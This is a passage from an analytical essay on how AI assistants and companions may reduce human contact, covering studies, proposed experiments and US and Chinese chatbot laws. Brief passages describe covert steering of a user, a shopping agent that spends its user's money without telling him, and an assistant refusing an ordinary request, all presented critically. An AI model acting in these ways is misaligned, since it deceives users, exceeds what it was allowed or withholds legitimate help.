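Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers publicly answer programmers' questions, has lost activity because of ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Experienced users and beginners both posted less, so ChatGPT wasn't replacing only simple questions.

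In May 2025, the technology newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* reported that monthly new questions had continued to fall, to about their level in 2009, soon after the site opened. AI can't explain the whole decline. Questions had been falling for years before ChatGPT, partly because the site already had answers to most common ones. Newcomers also complained about strict moderators who closed their questions. The 25% estimate comes from a comparison with other sites, which accounts for trends that affected programmers everywhere, but not for problems specific to Stack Overflow. It is therefore a better measure of ChatGPT's early effect than the whole fall since 2022. A decline can also cause further decline, since people have less reason to ask when fewer volunteers are there to answer.

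A programmer who asks an AI usually gets a faster answer. Future readers lose a public answer that might have helped thousands of people, and volunteers lose the chance to help and be thanked. These losses are externalities if the programmer ignores them, but they may still be smaller than the gains. Future readers can ask an AI too, and some will prefer that to a forum where moderators mark their questions as duplicates.

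Groups that people join for company may hold up better. *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, but found no decline in Reddit communities that discussed the same subjects. The paper suggests that stronger social ties protected the Reddit communities. Its data cover only the early period after ChatGPT's release, and it isn't certain that social ties explain the difference. Ann's call to her mother provided both information and company, since she rang for the recipe and stayed on the line to hear about the knee.

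### Who bears the losses

Companion users tend to have fewer friends than other people, as Zhang and colleagues found among users of Character.AI, so they have fewer people to withdraw from. A million companion users may therefore deprive fewer people of company than a million sociable users of practical AI do.

The people who do lose company may struggle to replace it. Cacioppo, Fowler and Christakis found that lonely people are often connected to one another and tend to be at the edges of social networks. Shalizi and Thomas's objection concerns only the cause of this pattern. So if lonely users withdraw, the friends they leave are more likely than average to be lonely too. A missed dinner is also a greater loss to them, as it would be to Ben if he were housebound.

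People with few ties may also benefit least as users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an account of Zhang and colleagues' survey, reports that such users have lower well-being when they seek emotional support from AI companions. If the companions cause some of this, these people could lose out both when their friends turn to AI and when they turn to it themselves.

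*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) suggests how such a gap might widen. Based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, it argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in. A fairly confident student might then start seeing people again and make new friends, while a despondent one drops his last friend. Interviews can't establish that the AI caused the difference, since the confident student might have done well anyway.

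Practical help from AI probably spreads the losses more thinly, across many mothers and colleagues who each get slightly fewer questions. But some people may depend on those questions. A retired electrician whose children used to ring about a tripped fuse may hear from them less, and he might find it hard to ask them to call for no particular reason. It would be useful to know how often a practical question leads to the only conversation an older relative has that day.

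Public policy could also shift losses onto people who can't pay for human care. Professor Sparrow fears that governments will give older people AI companions in place of proper reform. Families with money could still hire someone to visit. Older users left with a companion and no visitors could lose out, and so could their neighbours. Sparrow and his co-authors also expect widespread use of companions to reduce opportunities for mutual aid.

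### A study that would ask Ben

Zhao and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and the teams that ran the companion trials measured outcomes for the people they assigned to use AI or give it up, but didn't survey those people's friends. Other evidence is more direct but incomplete. Bursztyn and colleagues asked non-users what they lost because other students had social media accounts, but didn't ask about AI. Researchers have counted posts on Stack Overflow without measuring how its volunteers felt about having fewer questions to answer. The boyfriend in Chen and Hiniker's interviews appears only in his girlfriend's account.

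Researchers could test this directly by recruiting groups of four friends and picking one regular AI user in each. That person would give up AI for eight weeks in half of the groups, chosen at random, and for one day in the rest. The other three friends would carry on as usual and answer short surveys. The researchers would not tell them which kind of group they were in.

The surveys would ask how much time each friend spent with the chosen person and how much with anyone. Researchers need both figures. If Ann sees Ben more but Carla less, a researcher who measured only Ben's time with Ann would see a gain and miss Carla's loss. And if Ben sees his sister when Ann is no longer around, he may lose time with Ann without becoming lonelier. The surveys should also ask whether friends received fewer requests for help and, if so, whether they were sorry or relieved.

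The study would have to be large, because Ann would divide any extra time among several people. Giving up AI increased users' in-person contact by 0.18 standard deviations, so the effect on each friend could easily be 0.1 or less. Researchers would need about 1,460 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between friends' answers within a group. For an effect of 0.05, they would need about 5,900. Measuring everyone before the eight weeks begin would reduce these numbers, but the study would still be expensive.

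A different study, in a university dormitory, could also show whether people leave shared activities because others have left. Researchers could pay students to give up AI for a term, choosing none of the students on some floors and a quarter, half or three quarters on others. They would then compare the unpaid students across floors. If those students see more of other people on floors where more of their neighbours have stopped, other people's AI use was reducing the time they spent in company. If most of the change appears only once half the floor has stopped, that would suggest a threshold like the one at which the club emptied.

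Economists have used this design to measure other effects on bystanders. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young French jobseekers offered help finding work in each of 235 areas. The programme helped some people find jobs, partly by reducing the chances of jobseekers who weren't offered it. Looking only at the people who were helped would have overstated the programme's success.

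A dormitory study that banned all AI could leave students with less time for friends, because they now use AI for coursework and their essays would take longer without it. It would be better to run one version that blocked all AI and another that blocked only companion apps and personal conversations, though the second would be harder to enforce. Students also live among hundreds of possible friends, so the results might understate what a housebound man loses when his only visitor stops coming. To study that loss, researchers would have to recruit people like Daniel's father and ask them how they spend their Sundays.

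## Whether the assistant, the company or the law should act

Nobody has yet studied this loss by asking people like Ben, so its size is uncertain, but companies and legislators are already making decisions that affect it. If the loss is real and large enough to matter, an assistant could respond to it in each conversation, the company could change the product, or a government could make rules for every company.

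### Four replies about Sunday dinner

Ruth writes to her assistant, "Help me get out of Sunday dinners with my sister; I'd rather talk to you." She wants a message to send, but she has also complimented the assistant. The worst response would be for the assistant to thank her and promise her a much nicer evening than dinner with her sister.

If the assistant only has to avoid urging Ruth to withdraw from her sister Helen, it can help her write the message: "I'm going to stop coming on Sundays. Thank you for all the dinners." It can also offer to make the message warmer. Ruth loses nothing by getting this help, but Helen loses the dinners, even though the assistant hasn't encouraged Ruth to withdraw.

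The assistant would add a sentence about how Helen may see it: "She may wonder whether she did something wrong, so if she didn't, you could tell her that." Ruth would spend a few seconds reading it. Helen would still lose the dinners, but she might get an explanation, which could save her weeks of wondering.

An assistant that suggests involving other people by default would go a little further. It might say, "Would you rather see her less often, perhaps for lunch once a month? If not, here is a message that ends the dinners." This would annoy Ruth slightly, or more if she has already considered lunch and hates the idea. Helen benefits only if Ruth accepts, because she then keeps some of Ruth's company.

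Finally, the assistant could accept a worse result for Ruth. It could say, "I won't help you end the dinners, because your sister could lose a lot. I can help you talk to her about changing them." Ruth would then have to write the message herself or open another app. That is a small inconvenience, but Helen probably gains nothing from it, and a message Ruth writes while irritated may be less kind than the one the assistant would have written.

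### What the assistant can't know about Helen

Ruth's request fits several situations. Helen may have lost her husband in the spring and look forward to Sunday all week. She may remark on Ruth's weight every time she serves pudding. Or she may be sick of cooking and keep inviting Ruth out of duty, in which case the message would please them both. An old friend of Ruth's might have met Helen, but the assistant has only Ruth's account, and Ruth may not know how Helen feels either.

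The assistant could ask whether something has happened or whether Ruth is just tired of the dinners. This would let her mention any mistreatment, but it can't reveal what she doesn't know, and the question would soon annoy her if the assistant asked it every time she cancelled something. An assistant with memory of earlier conversations might have a record that Helen's husband died. That fact is relevant, but Ruth might be startled to see it again if she had mentioned it only while asking about probate.

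The assistant's ignorance makes some suggestions riskier than others. Suppose 100 people send Ruth's message, and the assistant suggests that they all keep seeing their sister now and then. Three people who would otherwise have stopped agree, and each pair of sisters is better off by 5. A fourth, whose sister bullies her, also agrees and loses 20, so the total falls by 5. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it is safer for an assistant to advise on how to leave than on whether to leave. Suggesting that Ruth explain her decision does less for Helen than a monthly lunch would, but it is much less likely to send anyone back to a bully.

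### Open reasons and hidden steering

An assistant could also favour Helen without telling Ruth. It could draft "Sorry, I can't make it this Sunday", which leaves the following Sunday open. It could tell Ruth that Helen will be heartbroken, which it can't know, or reply a little less warmly whenever Ruth decides to stay in. Any of these might lead to more dinners than honestly mentioning Helen's feelings would.

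But Ruth can read the honest sentence, decide whether it is true of Helen, and ignore it if she likes. She can't do that with a weak draft if she hasn't noticed that it is weak. A practical test is whether the influence would still work if the assistant explained it. An assistant could say "I mention this because your sister may be hurt" and still influence Ruth, but not "I worded this so that you would have to cancel again next week." The shopping agent that spent its user's money on animal welfare without telling him would also fail the test.

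Openness doesn't remove all influence, because people are more likely to accept whatever the assistant offers first. A company can reduce this influence by publishing the default and letting users switch it off. Ruth could then tell the assistant once that she doesn't want suggestions about her family.

### Different ideas of what a sister owes

Some families let anyone skip Sunday dinner, while others expect everyone to come unless they're ill. An assistant that tells Ruth she doesn't owe anybody her Sundays takes a side, just as it would if it told her that family comes first. The first answer may seem neutral to people who already believe it. Doherty made a similar complaint about therapists.

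The assistant would do better to ask Ruth how Helen is likely to take the message than to guess at Ruth's idea of family duty from her name or language. A woman from a very close family may be seeking help because she wants less of that duty. Ruth's answer would help the assistant choose the right words, and she could still reject her family's expectations.

### Features that bring other people in

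A company can do more than adjust individual replies. It can build shared conversations, so that Ruth and Helen can plan a holiday together with the assistant's help. It can have the assistant answer Ann's question about the lamb and add that her mother might have a trick of her own. It can also take over the dull work of arranging to meet, such as finding an evening that suits all five members of a quiz team.

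No published trial seems to have tested whether any of these features leads people to spend more time together. In the closest evidence, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to go ahead with it. Introductions might work too, since a third of the students who texted each other in the University of British Columbia's trial went on to swap contact details. A companion app could offer to introduce two willing users in the same town, provided the company took their safety seriously.

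The evidence for prompting users to contact other people is weaker. Some people who gave up AI for two weeks turned to relatives and colleagues instead, but they could no longer get a quick answer from AI. Ann would already have the recipe when she saw the prompt, so she would ring only if she felt like it. A suggestion to ring a friend might also do more good at the start of a conversation than after an hour, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough after talking to a flattering AI.

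Shared conversations could also put pressure on people who don't use AI. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a social media company can increase demand by making life worse for non-users. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads. If Ruth's family planned its gatherings in an AI app that required an account, Helen would have to sign up or miss the plans. Private conversations with an AI don't create this pressure, so a feature meant to bring people together could introduce it. Letting Helen join the conversation from a link, without an account, would avoid most of the problem.

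Some of the same researchers founded a company, Nomo, which works with large retailers and other firms to encourage people to put social media aside at the same time and do something sociable. They acknowledge that few people may adopt such schemes. But the idea could also work for AI, since someone who gives it up alone may find that everyone else is still busy with it.

### Counting people who don't use the product

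Time online and user ratings can both rise while Helen eats alone, so neither shows whether a feature helps people like her. To find out, a company could give the feature to a random half of a group of volunteers and also survey any friends who agreed to take part. Detecting a very small effect on friends would require 5,900 AI users. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but they would be only about one in 200,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

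The company shouldn't use the results to reward the assistant for every dinner that goes ahead. That score would count Clara's escape from her partner as a failure, and a model trained on it might learn to coax users. The company also shouldn't search Ruth's messages for signs of how Helen is doing, because Helen never agreed to that. It can compare two versions of a product using only volunteers.

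### When a considerate company loses users

If a company changes its assistant because it finds that the assistant keeps people at home, users who preferred the old version may leave for a rival. The risk is real, since people in one experiment tended to choose the flattering AI after talking to it for a few minutes. The company would lose business, while much of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers.

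The change could even leave those people worse off. Suppose a company's users skip an average of two evenings with friends a month because of its assistant, while users of a more engrossing rival skip four. The company redesigns its assistant, and the average among those who keep using it falls to 1.5. If a tenth of its users move to the rival, the average among all its original users is 1.75, which is still an improvement. If a fifth move, the average returns to two, and if more than a fifth move, their friends lose more evenings than before the redesign.

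Nobody knows how many users or how much income a company would lose, and the losses probably vary by feature. A company would lose few users by stopping its assistant from disparaging users' friends, and it might gain some by having the assistant help them pick a date for the quiz. Companion apps have more to lose than general-purpose assistants because their users come for companionship. The losses also depend on how a firm earns its money. If Ann pays a monthly fee for help with her work, the firm loses little when she closes the app at six, but a firm that sells advertising loses the income from showing her ads that evening.

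Competition also does nothing to discourage AI companies from drawing people away from each other. When Ann stays in, Ben loses her company and has more reason to try an AI himself, so the industry may gain another customer. Firms are unlikely to plan for this because no single firm can count on winning him, but they don't lose by it either.

Companies could agree on a common standard so that no signatory would gain by being less considerate than the others. But a newcomer could refuse to sign and attract the signatories' dissatisfied users. A law would bind the newcomer too, which is a strong argument for having one.

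### What laws on companion chatbots require

American states have passed several laws on companion chatbots since 2025, mainly to protect users, especially children. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

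New York's first law took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out a similar duty to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires that users of any age be told at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that they aren't talking to a human.

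California's law allows anyone "who suffers injury in fact" from a violation to sue for at least $1,000 per violation, even if they aren't a user. A bereaved parent might be able to use this, but it would hardly help Ben. He would have to show that the company broke one of the law's rules and that this caused his loss, and the company can obey every rule while its assistant keeps Ann company on Thursdays.

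In 2026, some states began to regulate how chatbots affect users' ties to other people. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. Those techniques include "outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends". Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists the same clause in the enacted law. Oregon requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

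New York's governor signed a second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It prohibits twelve kinds of feature for minors, including flattery, claims to have a personal relationship with the user, and encouragement "to self-isolate". Each violation can cost up to $25,000. This law and those of Washington and Oregon take effect on 1 January 2027.

A second California law imposes time limits for minors, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. It also requires the company to alert the parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The company must then do something for a person other than the user, though the purpose is still to protect the child.

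A teenager's friends and relatives may benefit from these rules, but only because the rules protect the teenager. New York's second law might even make it harder for an assistant to consider these other people. It prohibits using "matters personal to the user" that a minor mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Suppose a 16-year-old said last week that nobody else visits her grandfather. If she now asks for help cancelling Saturday's visit, the assistant may have to ignore that fact.

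Courts or regulators will have to decide how broadly such rules apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, says in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several of the New York law's categories are broad or undefined.

The laws also differ in whether they cover general-purpose assistants. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that California's and Washington's laws may cover them, because both define a companion chatbot by what it can do. New York's first law excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). New York's second law covers nearly any chatbot that can talk about more than one narrow subject.

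### China's rule on real relationships

China has come closer to protecting people outside the conversation. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover adults as well as children. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not pander to users, make them dependent and damage their real relationships. They also may not design a service to replace real social interaction.

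The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a move beyond controlling online content towards addressing a broader range of risks to society. Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compared the draft with the first New York and California laws. Xin argues that the American laws leave intimacy with an AI to individual choice and intervene only in emergencies such as suicide, while China treats such intimacy as part of a network of social relationships.

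Even so, the Chinese rules would do little for Ben. The ban on damaging relationships seems to apply when a service has made its user dependent, and Ann isn't dependent. The Measures also exclude question-answering services and work assistants that don't offer continuing emotional interaction, so they wouldn't cover the calls about recipes that her mother no longer gets. Fines in serious cases are only about $1,500 to $15,000, or up to $30,000 if somebody's life or health suffers. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

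The Measures require companies to accept complaints from the public as well as from users, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), so Ben could at least complain. But the Measures also encourage companies to develop companionship services for older people, which could give relatives like Daniel a reason to ring less often.

Proposals for new laws also focus on users. In *AI companions*, Demanuele and Arai warn that relying on companions could weaken people's empathy and their ability to handle disagreement, which would affect everyone around them. But the measures they suggest for Canada mostly concern privacy, online safety, therapy chatbots and children.

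None of these laws does much about practical help, where the evidence of displacement is strongest. That may be for the best, because no sensible law would require Ann to ring her mother before asking an AI for a recipe.

### Rules about design

Bursztyn and colleagues think their findings on social media most directly support government rules on particular design features, and such rules would suit AI too. A legislature could extend Washington's clause on isolation to adults. Isolated users would lose nothing worthwhile, because they don't benefit when a chatbot turns them against their family. The clause should still apply only to manipulation that prolongs a relationship with the chatbot, so that an assistant could lawfully advise Clara to leave her partner.

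The researchers also suggest that regulators could change the default number and type of notifications and let users opt back in. For AI companions, messages asking the user to come back could be off by default, and a user who liked a good-night message could turn it on.

They also mention a proposal that companies publish analyses of how their algorithms affect people. Starting in July 2027, California will require yearly reports on how often chatbots refer users to crisis services. Governments could ask the largest AI companies to test whether their products change how much time users spend with other people, and to publish the results. That would make it much easier to decide whether stricter rules are worthwhile.

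### Who would pay a tax on AI company

Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms others. Ann gains only 1 by staying in, so any tax above 1 would lead her to go to dinner, and Ben would keep the 6 he otherwise loses. In the club of a hundred people, a tax of just over 1 from the day the AI arrived would have kept the first 15 members from leaving. The other 85 would have stayed too, and nobody would have had to pay the tax.

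The same tax would bring no one back once the club had emptied. The first of the 85 to return would value an evening there at about 2, compared with 11 at home with the AI. Bringing that person back alone would take a tax of nearly 9, although all hundred members could restore the club by returning together.

A man with no friends nearby might value an evening alone at 4 and an evening with an AI at 7. His evenings with the AI deprive nobody of his company, so there is no harm to tax. A tax of 2 an evening would leave him 2 worse off, while a tax above 3 would send him back to sitting alone and benefit nobody.

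For social media, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a small tax could shrink the market and leave a larger share of users who truly benefit. A tax on AI company would also drive out people who gain little, such as Ann. But many of those who stayed would be people with few friends, who are more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. They would keep paying the tax even though they mostly don't cause the harm.

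The tax also raises practical problems. Bursztyn and colleagues ask whether firms could hide it from users or pay them to cancel it out, and whether it should apply to all use or only heavy use. With a general-purpose assistant, the tax office would also have to distinguish use for company from use for coursework. A tax on subscriptions would miss everyone who uses the free version.

A subsidy for human company would be fairer than the tax. A payment of just over 1 to everyone who came would have kept the club open just as surely. A council could also pay for the hall, a minibus or somebody to do the accounts. Taxpayers would pay for this, but the man with no friends would have somewhere to go.

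### Broad restrictions

Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions on adults' use of social media would make sense, because many people benefit from it. The case for restricting AI companions is weaker still, since a ban would take away some people's only regular conversation to give a few evenings back to people like Ben, who have other friends.

Children feel pressure to use social media because other children do, and this gives governments one more reason to restrict it. Something similar could be true of AI. If a school bans companion apps at lunchtime, every pupil has more people to talk to, including those who never used one. One pupil giving up the app wouldn't have that effect.

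But rules for children can also affect isolated adults. Under New York's second law, a company may not offer the prohibited features to anyone until it has checked that the person is an adult, and the user's word is not enough. A lonely man of 50 who doesn't trust the company with an age check would also lose his simulated companion.

### Comparing the assistant, the company and the law

| | What it can take into account | Source of its authority | Likely effect on absent people |
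|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The user's side of one case | The user's request and the company's published rules | Kinder messages and an occasional lunch |
| Company | Average effects on users and their friends, if it measures them | Ownership of the product and users' choice to use it | Possibly the largest, but competition limits it |
| Law | Evidence from companies and researchers | A public process in which non-users may have a say | Less manipulation, but little change in ordinary use |

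Nobody has directly compared the effects of action by the assistant, the company and the law, so the last column is a judgement. The company could probably do the most, because it can change the practical help that over a billion people use, which laws on AI companions barely cover. But it has the weakest claim to decide how much Ben should matter. Ann can stop using the product if she dislikes its influence on her, but Ben doesn't have that option because he was never a user. In a democracy he can at least vote for lawmakers, though no legislature knows enough about him and Ann to decide what they should do on Thursdays.

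The law, companies and the assistant could sensibly divide the work according to what each can do. Legislatures could ban manipulation for users of all ages and require the largest companies to publish how their products affect human contact, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for being the only one to study these effects. Companies could then keep only the features that helped friends see each other. The assistant would only need to tell Ruth, once and openly, that Helen may wonder what she did wrong.
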